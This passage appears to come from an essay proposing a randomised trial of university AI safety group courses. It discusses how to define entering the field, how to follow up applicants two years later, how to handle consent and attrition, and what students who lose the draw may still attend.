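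The groups would also have to agree before the trial on what counts as entering the field. They could define it as having, two years after applying, a full-time paid job aimed mainly at reducing risks from AI, and record training programmes, PhDs and capabilities work separately. Every group would need to use the same wording when asking applicants about their existing interest. Someone outside the groups would then try equally hard to trace every applicant, without knowing who had won a place.

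Applicants would have to consent before the draw, both to taking part and to a search for them two years later. Those who lost the draw would have little reason to keep in touch, and their missing replies could ruin the comparison, as in the animal advocacy trials. A shared database such as Talent Commons could hold the records, but only for people who agreed to stay in it. Paying everyone to answer a short survey would help and probably cost less than running the courses.

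The groups would also have to decide what students who lost the draw for a place on the course could still attend. If these students could come to the socials, talks and retreats, the trial would measure the effect of the course alone. Excluding them from everything would measure more of the group's effect, but few organisers would want to turn interested students away for two years.
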